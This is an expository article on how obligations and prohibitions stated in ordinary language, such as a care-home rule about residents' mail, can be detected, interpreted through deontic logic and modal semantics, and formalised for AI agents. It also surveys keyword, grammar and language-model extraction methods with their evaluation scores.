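# Extracting Obligations and Prohibitions from Natural Language for Ethical AI Agents

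## What it takes to turn a sentence into a rule for an agent

People state many of their norms in ordinary sentences, such as "you must return the deposit", "no phones on the ward" or "don't stare". Extracting obligations and prohibitions from natural language means finding such sentences, analysing them, and converting them into rules that an artificial agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) can reason with. The work draws on linguistics for the meaning of words such as "must" and "may", on deontic logic (the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission) for the reasoning, and on computer science for the agents. Its practical aim is an agent that follows the rules of the people around it without a programmer having to code each one.

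### Norms and the sentences that state them

A norm is a standard that makes some action obligatory, prohibited or permitted for a person or agent, called its bearer, in some circumstances. A norm statement is a sentence that expresses a norm. Different statements can express the same norm, as when a sign on a wall reads "No smoking" and a waiter says "You can't smoke in here". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made this distinction in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his Gifford Lectures *Norm and Action*. He called the words the "norm-formulation" and used the term broadly enough to include a traffic light or a look. A program that has stored a sentence has the formulation, but whether it also has the norm depends on what it can do with the sentence.

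Definitions of "norm" differ in how much they require of the community. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand that others follow it. On that definition, a handbook rule that all the staff ignore is not a norm. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, treat the two conditions separately because people often condemn what they commonly do, and they give cheating as an example. Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, with no mention of a community. The looser sense is more practical for work on text, since a handbook page doesn't show how many people obey it.

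The deontic categories are obligation, prohibition and permission, and "not" connects them. An action is prohibited exactly when it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted exactly when it is not prohibited. Write O for obligatory, F for prohibited (forbidden), P for permitted and *a* for an action:

- F(*a*) = O(not *a*)
- P(*a*) = not F(*a*) = not O(not *a*)
- O(*a*) = F(not *a*) = not P(not *a*)

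One category is therefore enough to define the other two. *The Logic of Morality* (2000) explains that von Wright's first system started from permission, and his later paper *Deontic Logics* offers "forbidden that not" as another reading of "obligatory that". The position of "not" changes the meaning. "Not permitted to open", or not P(open), is a prohibition, while "permitted not to open", or P(not open), only leaves people free to abstain.

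Whether "permitted" means the same as "not prohibited" is disputed. Von Wright came to deny that the negation of obligation could define permission, and Ross (1968) disagreed with him in *Directives and Norms*. Suppose an agent's handbook has no rule about reading a postcard that lies face up on a table. The agent may read it if whatever is not prohibited is permitted, but not if a permission exists only where somebody has granted one. Malle and colleagues lean towards caution, suggesting that a robot compare a goal with its duties in the current context and ask a person if nothing matches.

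### A sentence from a care home

Take an invented example. A care home has this sentence in its staff rules: "Staff may not open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to." The home now acquires an assistant agent that sorts the post and runs errands, and its manager gives the agent the rules. A new human employee would read the sentence once and mostly get it right. The agent's designers have more to settle:

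- Does "may not" forbid opening the mail, or allow staff to leave it closed, or report that they perhaps won't open it?
- Is the agent "staff"? Whoever wrote the sentence was probably thinking of people.
- Who is "them"? If a resident asked the night nurse on Monday, may the agent open a letter on Tuesday?
- What counts as mail? A parcel probably does, but a pharmacy leaflet or an email is harder.
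- What counts as asking? The resident might nod, or have made a standing request last year, or have a daughter who telephones on her behalf.

Before acting, an agent that plans has to determine whether a possible action complies with the rule. It needs to know the rule's bearer (staff), the action (opening), the condition under which the rule holds (the item is a resident's mail) and any exceptions (the resident has asked). It also needs a way to tell whether each of these applies in a given case, which the sentence doesn't provide. Von Wright identified part of this difficulty in his 1951 paper *Deontic Logic*, where "act" can mean a kind of act, such as theft, or an individual case. The care home's rule prohibits a kind of act, but the agent opens one particular envelope, so something has to establish that opening it is an act of that kind.

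Getting from text to action takes roughly the following steps. A system first picks out the norm statements from the surrounding text, works out what each modal (a word such as "must", "may" or "should") means in its sentence, and identifies the bearer, action, condition and exceptions. It then translates the result into a formula or rule with a fixed meaning (formalisation), and either resolves the ambiguities or refers them to a person. Grounding then links the rule's terms to facts that the agent can observe and actions that it can take, so that "mail" refers to the envelope in the tray. Finally, the agent or a separate checker compares each planned action with the rules. Early mistakes carry through to later steps. If the system drops the "unless" clause, for example, even a flawless checker will stop the agent from opening a letter for a blind resident who has just asked it to.

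### Statutes, handbooks and talk

The difficulty depends on the kind of text. Drafters of laws and contracts try to be definite, using numbered clauses and defined terms. But the parts of a single rule may be many pages apart, with the exception in the next subsection and a definition near the end. Much of a statute also defines a status or a relationship without requiring or prohibiting anything.

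Organisations' written policies look similar to laws, and some computer scientists have treated the two alike. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) argued that institutional rules have "exactly the same character as legal provisions", and they proposed formalising an airline's refund rules or a bank's charges. Their view seems right for a table of charges, but it is less convincing for the sentence about mail, which has no definitions and relies on readers knowing how a care home works.

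In everyday talk, people mention norms in passing and express them with varying strength. English terms range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research Malle and colleagues found that people largely agreed on how to order such terms by strength. People also mix norms with descriptions of what others do. Olson and Forbus contrast the norm "You should not eat on the bus" with "People never eat on the bus", a claim about behavior that anyone could check by observing passengers.

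Explicit instruction is also rare in ordinary life, according to Malle and colleagues, but an agent would learn very little about prohibitions by watching people instead. When the staff of a care home obey the rule about mail, they do nothing that would reveal the rule to an observer, so a sentence may be the only readily available evidence that it exists.

### From deontic logic to language models

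Leibniz observed around 1670 that the permitted, the prohibited and the obligatory relate to one another as the possible, the impossible and the necessary do. Ernst Mally built a formal system of "ought" in 1926, but it failed because it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, date the full emergence of modern deontic logic to von Wright's work in the early 1950s. His 1951 paper gave later researchers a workable notation for obligation and permission, but not a method for translating English sentences into formulas.

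Sergot, Sadri and their colleagues at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen, into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the work in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and Sergot and colleagues put the complete program at about 500 rules. In a first approximation, the Act's first clause became a rule that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the U.K. on or after the day the Act came into force and at least one parent was a British citizen or settled in the U.K. at the time of the birth.

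To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. Some conditions lead to further rules, and others require an answer from the user, such as whether Peter was born in the U.K. The program can also display the chain of rules behind its answer.

Most of the early rules had to be revised. A later subsection applies only to people who are not already citizens under the earlier ones, so the rules had to record the section under which a person acquires citizenship. Under another section, a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry, so "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date". Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error, at least for existing legislation.

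The program handled most exceptions easily with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. It therefore applied an exception to a person only if it could prove that the person fell under it. The care-home rule could work the same way, with the agent leaving the mail shut unless it can establish that the resident asked. The method did not work for abandoned babies, whom the Act presumes to be citizens "unless the contrary is shown". Under plain negation as failure, a baby whose parents nobody can identify does not qualify, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. The team worked around this by having the program ask the user for the negative facts.

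The program leaves an agent's designer with two gaps. First, it has no logic of obligation, which the team could do without because the Act is largely definitional. Where the Act gives the Secretary of State discretion (he "may" read twelve months as six years), they wrote a second rule that applies if he decides to do so. Second, the program relies on the user to observe the world. For vague phrases such as "good character", it returns a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. That answer is sensible for an official but less useful to an agent that has to act.

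Designers of norm-reasoning agents worked on connecting norms to action, and many built on the BDI (belief-desire-intention) model, in which an agent has beliefs and goals and adopts ready-made plans from a library when events trigger them. Standard BDI interpreters had no mechanism for norms, so a designer had to hard-code any behaviour that norms should influence. Some early remedies blocked parts of the plan library or replaced the agent's goals with fulfilling norms. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues objected in *Nu-BDI* (2012) that these designs restricted the agent more than the norms required.

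In their own design, a norm is a record that specifies an obligation or prohibition, the agents and roles it binds, the action and any limits on its details, and the conditions that activate and end the norm. In one of their emergency planning examples, a norm forbids all agents to evacuate people into an unsafe area. When the agent comes to believe that area 3 is unsafe, the interpreter creates a specific prohibition for area 3, then deletes it once the area is safe again. The agent marks plans that would break a norm and prefers the others. If no compliant plan reaches the goal, the agent may violate norms selectively, a few at a time.

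The care-home sentence fits this format fairly well. It becomes a prohibition on staff that is active when an item is a resident's mail and ends when the resident asks. But a person has to read the sentence and put it into the format, because the norms in *Nu-BDI* are already in formal notation.

There may be far too many norms for people to do all of that reading. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which prescriptions applied in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms in the answers belonged to only one scene. If that is typical, the number of rules grows with the number of situations an agent can meet. But the figure comes from initial research and may be too high, because people who see one scene at a time may well name the norms peculiar to it. The conditions for applying a rule are also hard to write down, because a context depends on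 the place, the hour, the event and who is present in what role. Norms change too, and *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists continuous updating among the basic properties of the human norm system.

Olson and Forbus cite the 2019 paper for the view that coding such knowledge by hand is not feasible, but the paper's own conclusion is more guarded. Malle and colleagues are at least as critical of agents that learn only by observation, partly because most such agents cannot state what they have learned or recognise that two norms conflict. They recommend a hybrid, in which designers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and the agent revises it through instruction, observation and requests for advice. They also suggest confining a robot to a limited domain, such as a nursing home. The case against hand-coding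 is therefore strong for a robot that goes everywhere, but rather weak for one rule about mail, which a programmer could write in an afternoon. It is stronger for the whole handbook, with its yearly revisions, and for the unwritten rules of the common room.

Before language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to continue it), software that read norms depended on hand-built grammars, dictionaries and extraction rules. The system of Olson and Forbus needs an explicit expectation of human behaviour to work out that "run" in "You can run in the park" refers to people running, not water. A language model can process such a sentence in almost any wording without a new rule for each. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (multi-agent systems), suggested that agents with this ability could do without norms specified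 in advance in brittle symbolic form. They imagine a childcare robot looking after a child under three who wants a large pair of scissors. The robot consults its language model, which identifies two norms that fetching the scissors would violate and proposes safety scissors instead, with the mother's consent. They did not build or test the robot.

A designer can use a language model to translate "Staff may not open a resident's mail" into a formal rule. Language models also make a second route possible, which is to leave the rule in English and have the model judge each case. A formal rule can be inspected and gives the same verdict for the same inputs. The English version needs no translation, but what its words cover isn't fixed in advance. Both routes still need grounding. As Savarimuthu and colleagues point out, a model's replies are text, so designers have to map them onto actions the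 agent can execute, and map what the agent perceives into words the model can use.

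## How ordinary words express obligation and permission

A system has to interpret words such as "must" and "may" correctly, whether its designer turns a rule into a formula or leaves it in English for a language model. A simple program might use a small dictionary that maps "must" to obligation, "may" to permission and "may not" to prohibition. It would make frequent mistakes, because every English modal can express more than one deontic category, and the most common ones also have everyday uses unrelated to norms.

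### One word, several flavours

Linguists use "flavour" for the kind of necessity or possibility that a modal expresses in a particular use. Deontic uses concern rules, epistemic uses concern what is known, ability uses concern what someone is capable of, and teleological uses concern the means to a goal. One sentence can often have more than one flavour:

- "The night nurse must be in the office" is a norm if it comes from the rota, and a guess if it comes from a colleague who has just noticed the light on.
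- "The porter can use the back stairs" is about permission in the staff rules, and about ability after his knee operation.
- "You have to press the green button" could be a safety rule, or just the way to open the door.

"Have to" is especially flexible, and von Fintel (2006), in *Modality and Language*, identifies five flavours of meaning for it. "Visitors have to leave by six pm" states a hospital regulation, "It has to be raining" draws a conclusion from seeing wet umbrellas, and "I have to sneeze" reports a physical need. He classes a stern father's "You have to go to bed in ten minutes" as bouletic, or based on someone's desires. But the father is still telling the child what to do, so a system that kept only sentences backed by a written rule would miss this obligation.

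Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, groups deontic, teleological and bouletic uses together because all concern choosing a best option. She grants that a deontic use is hard to tell from a teleological one whose goal is to stay within the rules. Grammar sometimes separates the uses, though. Two neighbours who don't want a fence but have to build one under city regulations can say "We need to put up a fence", whereas "We need a fence" would suggest that they want one.

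The verb that follows a modal is another clue to the modal's meaning. According to von Fintel, a verb for a state allows both readings, so "He has to be in his office" can express a duty or an inference. A verb for an event typically rules out the inference, as in "He has to see his doctor this afternoon". *Learning what must and can must and can mean*, a study of speech to and by young children, found robust correlations between flavour and aspect (the grammatical marking of how an event unfolds in time), which children could use to work out that a modal has several meanings. A program could use the same clue, although these correlations may not hold in documents such as staff handbooks.

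### Kratzer's analysis

The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, argued that such words each have a single meaning that is relative to something else, rather than a separate meaning for each flavour, in the way that "bank" has two. The handbook article *Modality* (2011) explains why, using the sentence "John may watch TV". John's permission could come from his father, his mother, a dormitory or a prison, and a list of meanings would need a different "may" for each. A speaker can also add "in view of his father's orders" without repeating herself, which suggests that "may" alone does not specify who or what gives the permission.

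Kratzer's account, in the fuller form that she gave it later and clarified in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012), goes in four steps:

1. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and any sentence without a modal is true in some worlds and false in others. A modal quantifies over worlds. "Must" works like "every", and "may" and "can" work like "some".
2. Only worlds that share the relevant facts count. Kratzer calls this set of facts the modal base.
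3. A set of ideals, such as laws, wishes or aims, ranks the remaining worlds. This set is the ordering source. World *u* is at least as good as world *v* if every ideal that holds in *v* also holds in *u*.
4. The best worlds are those with no strictly better world among the rest. "Must *q*" is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds, and "may *q*" is true if *q* holds in at least one.

Write *f*(*w*) for the facts and *g*(*w*) for the ideals at the world *w* where someone utters the sentence. Then:

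- *u* ≤ *v* exactly when {*p* in *g*(*w*) : *p* is true in *v*} ⊆ {*p* in *g*(*w*) : *p* is true in *u*}
- Best(*f*, *g*, *w*) = the worlds in which everything in *f*(*w*) is true and to which no other such world is strictly preferable under ≤
- "must *q*" is true at *w* exactly when *q* is true in every world in Best(*f*, *g*, *w*)
- "may *q*" is true at *w* exactly when *q* is true in some world in Best(*f*, *g*, *w*)

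Context supplies both *f* and *g*, unless the speaker names them with a phrase such as "according to the hospital regulations".

An analysis of words like "must" needs to represent facts and ideals separately because people break rules. Von Fintel imagines a city that bans all double parking and fines anyone guilty of it. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" ought to be true. But in worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks and Robin pays no such fine, so an analysis based only on those worlds would make the sentence false. In Kratzer's version, the modal base contains the fact that Robin double-parked. Among the worlds that share this fact, the ones that best comply with the bylaws are those in which Robin pays.

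In the care home, a hospital letter for a resident, Mrs Hale, is in the tray. She hasn't asked the staff to open it, but she has told her daughter that she wants her hospital letters open and ready to read by breakfast. These facts are the modal base. For simplicity, the agent can only open the letter or leave it shut. A carer says, "The letter has to stay shut."

| Ordering source | If the agent opens the letter | If the agent leaves it shut | "The letter has to stay shut" |
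|---|---|---|---|
| House rules: staff open a resident's mail only if the resident has asked them to | ideal fails | ideal holds | true |
| Mrs Hale's wishes: her hospital letters are open by breakfast | ideal holds | ideal fails | false |

The words and the facts are the same in both rows. An agent that hears the carer has to know whether she is talking about the rules or about what Mrs Hale would like.

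If a designer puts both ideals into one ordering source, neither world is better than the other, so both are among the best. "The agent may open the letter" and "the agent may leave it shut" are then both true, and neither action is obligatory. *Modality* discusses a similar example of Kratzer's, in which one judge has held goat owners liable for damage by their goats and another has held that they are not. No world satisfies both rulings, so an analysis that considers only worlds satisfying both makes every sentence with "must" trivially true, even "Murder must not be a crime". The ordering source fixes this problem for the semantics, but it is less helpful for an agent because it turns a clash between two norms into permission to do either thing. A cautious designer would probably want the agent to report the clash.

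Kratzer's analysis also runs in the opposite direction from extraction. It starts with a set of ideals and determines whether a sentence is true, while a program reading a handbook starts with the sentences and has to find the ideals. Kaufmann discusses a related objection by Nauze (2008), that Kratzer's own examples of ideals contain no modals, but real laws are full of deontic words, such as the Dutch provision that it is "forbidden" to sell tobacco to people under 16. Kaufmann doesn't think the objection refutes the theory, but it does mean that somebody has to work out from the text of a law what happens in a world that complies with it. For the rule about mail, the ideal would be "no member of staff opens a resident's mail unless the resident asks". A program can produce that ideal only after interpreting "may not" as a prohibition.

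The four steps also do not identify who bears the obligation, because the modal applies to a whole state of affairs. Von Fintel's example is "Jimmy ought to go in his crib now", said of a six-month-old baby. The duty is presumably a parent's, even though Jimmy is the subject of the sentence.

### "Must" and "should"

"Must" and "should" both express necessity, but "must" is stronger. Von Fintel's example "You ought to call your mother, but of course you don't have to" sounds natural. Kaufmann points out that the reverse sounds contradictory, as in saying that Mary has to get her cat vaccinated but it isn't the case that she ought to. Linguists therefore call "must" and "have to" strong necessity modals, and "should" and "ought to" weak ones. Vander Klok and Hohaus treat strength as a third dimension of modal meaning, besides flavour and force (necessity or possibility). They illustrate it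 with an example from von Fintel and Iatridou (2008), in which employees must wash their hands and non-employees really ought to as well.

Speakers can also admit more freely that they will ignore a "should" than a "must". "I should go to confession, but I'm not going to" sounds fine, but the same sentence with "must" sounds odd. Von Fintel credits Ninan (2005) with exploring this contrast.

One way to fit weak necessity into Kratzer's scheme is to rank the best worlds a second time, using softer ideals. Suppose the home's rules require staff to knock before they enter a bedroom, and it is good manners to say good morning. Staff knock in all of the best worlds, so they must knock. They say good morning only in those that rank best the second time, so they should say it but don't have to. It is unsettled whether this account is right. The handbook chapter *Weak Necessity* describes the relation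 between "ought" and "must" as a considerable challenge for deontic logic and formal semantics, and evaluates two frameworks for degrees of necessity that have complementary strengths.

"Should" is hard to translate into a notation with only one symbol for obligation, O. If "Staff should say good morning" becomes O(greet), the agent may treat a lapse in manners as seriously as opening someone's letter. If the program discards the sentence as advice, the agent loses a norm that residents care about. The word alone doesn't show how serious the writer was, because managers often write "should" as a polite "must". Keeping the original modal alongside the formula is easy and lets a person check the interpretation later.

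### What "ought" depends on

"Ought" also raises a problem about information. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) illustrate it in *Ifs and Oughts* with a case they trace through Derek Parfit to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| What the rescuers do | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if the miners are in B |
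|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems right that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one shaft or the other. By ordinary logic, then, either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the first claim.

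If "ought" refers to the best choice in light of all the facts, then "we ought to block neither" is false, because blocking the right shaft would save everyone. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this "ought" is useless to people who have to decide without all the facts. If "ought" refers instead to the best choice given what the decision-maker knows, it is hard to explain how an adviser can disagree with the rescuers. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A might tell them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." She is disagreeing with them, not making a claim about their evidence. Giving the word both senses doesn't help much, because a second adviser might understand the flow of the water better than the rescuers without knowing where the miners are, and her advice would fit neither sense.

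Their own proposal evaluates "ought" relative to an information state *i*, the set of worlds compatible with what is known. A function *d* selects the worlds in *i* that are best given that information, and "it ought to be that *q*" is true if *q* holds throughout *d*(*i*). New information can change the ranking itself, so a world that belongs to both *i*₁ and a smaller state *i*₂ inside it can be in *d*(*i*₁) but not in *d*(*i*₂). For example, a world in which both shafts stay open is among the best while the miners' location is unknown, but not once it is known. Under Kratzer's definition, by contrast, a new fact removes some worlds and leaves the rest in the same order, as long as the ideals stay the same.

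Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "*q*" from "if *p*, then *q*" and "*p*", is not valid for such conditionals. They review and reject several less drastic answers from the literature, and argue that most everyday uses of the rule are still legitimate.

A designer can learn from the case without settling that dispute. Suppose the home's guidance is that Mrs Hale should have an urgent letter at once, even if she is asleep, and that any other letter should wait until she wakes. If the agent can't tell whether a letter is urgent, it should ask the nurse, although asking takes time and would be unnecessary if the agent knew the answer. A program that considered the two cases separately would conclude that it should either wake Mrs Hale or wait. Kolodny and MacFarlane give a stranger inference. We ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that we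 ought to block A. But if the miners are in A, we ought to block A. Therefore the miners are not in A. By the same reasoning, the agent could wrongly conclude from its duty to ask the nurse that the letter isn't urgent. It avoids both mistakes if it applies a conditional "should" only after establishing the condition, and never infers the facts from the norm.

### "Must not", "need not" and "may not"

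"Not" can apply to the modal itself or only to the action, and English word order doesn't show which one a speaker means. Each modal has its own habits:

| Words | Reading | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| "must not open" | obligatory not to open | O(not open) |
| "need not open", "does not have to open" | not obligatory to open | not O(open) |
| "may not open" | prohibited | not P(open) |
| "may not open" | permitted not to | P(not open) |
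| "may not open" | perhaps will not | no norm |
| German "muss nicht öffnen" | not obligatory to open | not O(open) |
| German "darf nicht öffnen" | prohibited | not P(open) |

Translating German word by word can change what a rule requires. "Muss" corresponds to "must", but "Er muss nicht zuhause bleiben" means "he doesn't have to stay at home", not "he must not stay at home". A literal translation of a German care home handbook would turn such an exemption for staff into a ban. "Darf nicht" is the usual form for a prohibition, though Kaufmann notes that "Wir dürfen hier nicht aussteigen" can also mean that this is the wrong stop for our destination.

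The linguist Yanovich reports a classification by Iatridou and Zeijlstra (2013) that puts obligation modals into three groups. "Must", "should" and Dutch "moeten" resist negation, so "not" applies to the action rather than the obligation. "Need" without "to", German "brauchen" and Dutch "hoeven" require a negative context, which is why "You need not worry" is grammatical and "You need worry" is not. "Have to" and German "müssen" occur with or without negation, and when they are negated, "not" applies to the obligation. The groups are useful for a lookup table, but they don't explain why "must" and "müssen" differ, and in 2006 von Fintel called most such facts mysterious.

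Even a correct table doesn't show whether "must not" expresses a prohibition or an inference. "He must not have any cake" is a prohibition, but "He must not be home" is usually an inference from evidence such as dark windows.

"May not" is harder because all three of its readings make sense in the care-home rule, "Staff may not open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to", and they give the "unless" clause different work:

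- On the first reading, opening the mail is prohibited until the resident asks, and her request lifts the prohibition.
- On the second, staff are free to leave the mail shut until the resident asks. Her request ends that freedom, so they then have to open it, because "not permitted not to open" means the same as "obligatory to open".
- The third is a forecast, that perhaps staff won't open the mail unless somebody asks. It would suit a leaflet that warns families about delays.

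So an agent with the second reading could open any letter it liked, and would regard a resident's request as an order.

Von Fintel's generalisation favours the first reading for a rule. When "may" is deontic, "not" negates the permission, as in "He may not have any cake", and when "may" is epistemic, "not" belongs to what follows, as in "He may not be home". There are exceptions. In the example of the conflicting judgments, *Modality* counts "Goat owners may not be liable for damage caused by their goats" as true if it means that the law leaves open the possibility that they are not liable. In speech, stress can also bring out the second reading: "You may come or you may *not* come, as you like." For the care-home sentence, the source is better evidence of the meaning than the grammar is. A list of staff rules is unlikely to include a forecast, and a home has little reason to announce that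 staff may leave other people's letters alone. The first reading is almost certainly right, but a program given the sentence without its heading has less evidence for it.

### What "you may" suggests

If the manager tells a carer, "You may sort the post before breakfast", the carer will assume that she doesn't have to. The definitions above don't include this in the meaning of "may". Whatever holds in all the best worlds also holds in some of them, so "must" implies "may", and obligatory actions are also permitted. *Modality* compares "must" and "may" to "every student is home" and "some student is home".

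The comparison also helps to explain the carer's assumption. Someone who says that some students are home suggests that not all of them are, since otherwise she would have said so. In the same way, a manager who wanted the post sorted before breakfast could have said "must", and her choice of the weaker word suggests that it is optional. The philosopher Paul Grice called an inference of this kind an implicature. Unlike a logical consequence, it can disappear without contradiction: "You may open it. In fact, you must." (Permissions with "or" suggest still more. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally leaves you free to take either, and classical modal logic doesn't deliver that result.)

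A formal rule for "may" has to include or leave out the suggestion that the person also need not act. P(sort), the permission to sort the post, is compatible with a duty to sort it, but adding P(not sort) rules that duty out. In the British Nationality Act, where the Secretary of State "may" read twelve months as six years, the freedom to refuse is the point of the provision. But a handbook that says "The nurse in charge may enter a locked bedroom in an emergency" could also require her to check on every resident when the alarm sounds. It seems safer to store only the permission and treat "need not" as an assumption that another rule can cancel.

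The care-home sentence has the same gap. It suggests that staff may open a letter once the resident has asked, but it doesn't make clear whether they must. Most residents who ask will expect staff to open the letter.

A modal can also create a norm instead of reporting one. Von Fintel mentions work by Kamp and by Lewis on using "may" to grant permission, and by Ninan on using "must" to issue commands. When Mrs Hale tells the agent "You may open my letter", she gives it permission it didn't have before. If a cleaner tells the agent "You may open her letter", he is reporting what he believes the rule is, and he could be wrong.

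### Norm statements without a modal verb

Many norm statements contain no modal verb. Some use an adjective, participle or noun instead. Kaufmann lists "obligated", "supposed", "required" and "under an obligation" for duties, and "allowed", "permitted" and "has the right" for permissions. She also includes the comparative "You better leave now". These forms tend to have fewer possible flavours than modal verbs, so "Staff are required to knock" is easier to classify than "Staff have to knock". Other sentences have no visible marker. Von Fintel's example is "Sandy is the person to talk to", which means roughly that Sandy is the person one ought to talk to.

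An imperative such as "Leave residents' letters sealed" has no modal verb and no stated subject, so the reader has to infer both whom it applies to and what force it has. Imperatives do not always express obligations, because people also use them for invitations ("Have a biscuit"), good wishes ("Get well soon") and recipes.

Generics, sentences about what people of some kind do in general, can also express prohibitions. "We don't open other people's post here" has the grammar of a description, like Olson and Forbus's "People never eat on the bus". But a carer who says it to a new colleague holding a letter opener is telling him to stop. "We" and "here" help to mark it as a norm, and so does the occasion, since the carer would have no reason to say it unless the colleague was about to open someone else's post.

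Indirect requests can use a modal verb that doesn't literally express obligation. If someone says "Can you leave that for Mrs Hale?" to an agent that is opening an envelope, the sentence is literally a question about ability, but an agent that answers "yes" and keeps opening the envelope has misunderstood it. "That letter is private" doesn't literally request anything, but most people who heard it while opening the letter would put it down.

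Laws sometimes state only the penalty. Kaufmann quotes a Massachusetts provision under which anyone who sells a cigarette to a person under 18 "shall be punished" by a fine of at least $100. Read literally, it places a duty on whoever imposes the fine, and the prohibition on the seller has to be inferred. The version she consulted in 2025 also explicitly bans sales to anyone under 21. When a law has no explicit ban, a program can't infer one from the sentence pattern alone, because "Whoever takes a guest meal shall pay four pounds" has much the same form and prohibits nothing.

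## Finding the sentences that state norms

Many sentences in a staff handbook don't state norms. The care home's handbook might describe the history of the building, list the times of the post and state that "this edition shall apply from 1 March". A detection system has to separate sentences like these from norms such as "Staff may not open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to". Some systems do only this, while others also identify the type of norm (here, a prohibition), the party it concerns (staff) or the exact words that express it.

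Even deciding whether a sentence states a norm, yes or no, depends on a definition. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU decisions are full of sentences such as "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption", which regulate nobody. The paper counts a sentence as regulatory only if it contains an actor, a "must" or "shall", and an action. If one sentence requires citizens to separate their recyclables and the next sets out when they must do it and the fine, only the first counts. This definition suits the paper's purpose of measuring how densely EU law regulates. But an agent needs the second sentence too, so a system that scores well on this definition could still leave out part of a rule.

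### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a detection system against a gold standard, the labels that human annotators gave to the same sentences. Precision is the share of the sentences marked by the system that state a norm. Recall is the share of all norm-stating sentences that the system marks. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

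Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026), in *EURO-5K*, provide a real example. Their dataset covers a single kind of norm in EU law, the duty to report information to an authority. Of the 788 sentences in the test set, 263 state such a duty. Their simplest program looks for "shall" or "must" together with a verb such as "submit" or "report". It marked 66 sentences, of which 60 were correct, and missed the other 203:

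- Precision = 60 / 66 = 0.909
- Recall = 60 / 263 = 0.228
- F1 = 2 × 0.909 × 0.228 / (0.909 + 0.228) = 0.365

This program would look much better if judged by accuracy, the share of all sentences labeled correctly. It labeled 579 of the 788 sentences correctly, or 73%, but a program that marked nothing would reach 67%.

Koniaris and colleagues ran several other methods on the same test set:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
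|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.909 | 0.228 | 0.365 |
| Grammar rules | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with five examples in the prompt | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.762 |
| Legal-BERT, trained on the dataset | 0.850 | 0.921 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the dataset | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.891 |

Recall matters more when a person checks the output. A false alarm then takes a few seconds to dismiss, but a missed rule probably stays missed, and the agent may open a letter that it should have left alone. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which describes a system for turning instruction documents into rules, therefore aims for high recall in its first step and leaves cleanup to later steps. It also requires the model to copy each passage word for word, so that a program can check that the passage exists. Low precision is more serious without a human check, because every false alarm may become an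 invented rule.

### Keywords, grammar and recurrent networks

In an early system, Kiyavitskaya and others (2008) used word lists, grammars and hand-written rules of thumb to extract rights and obligations from American and Italian regulations. According to *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), they showed that obligations often appear inside conditions and exceptions that shallow patterns can't handle. Word lists also have trouble with modal flavour, and they miss norms stated without a modal.

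Grammar rules are more selective. Brandsma and colleagues' program uses a parser, software that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. The program looks for a main verb that goes with "must" or "shall", then follows the grammatical links from that verb to a noun for someone who can act. In "Citizens must separate their recyclables", the links lead from "separate" to "Citizens". To recognise such nouns, the program looks them up in ConceptNet, a public database of word meanings.

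They compared these rules with a classifier built on Legal-BERT, a version of the language model BERT trained on legal text. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context. The two methods had similar accuracy on sentences from a hand-labelled set of about 7,200 (0.80 for the grammar rules and 0.84 for Legal-BERT), but they made different mistakes. The grammar rules missed "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties" because "it" isn't a noun for an actor, and they missed duties of the ISSB because the abbreviation wasn't in the database. Legal-BERT got these right but wrongly accepted a sentence that begins "The data exchange shall comply", whose subject is a process.

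Both accuracies apply only to sentences that passed a filter for "shall" or "must". The filter would have removed the care home's "Staff may not open" before either method could classify it.

Norms that run over several lines pose a different problem. A contract may say "The Supplier shall:" and continue, two items down, "not transfer any Personal Data to any other third parties". That item has no modal or subject of its own. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Michos (2018) addressed this problem in *Obligation and Prohibition Extraction Using Hierarchical RNNs* with recurrent neural networks, which process words in order and carry information forward from earlier ones. Law students labelled the clauses of 100 service agreements, and a paralegal checked every label. The labels separated obligations from prohibitions, and list items from ordinary sentences, but there was no label for permission.

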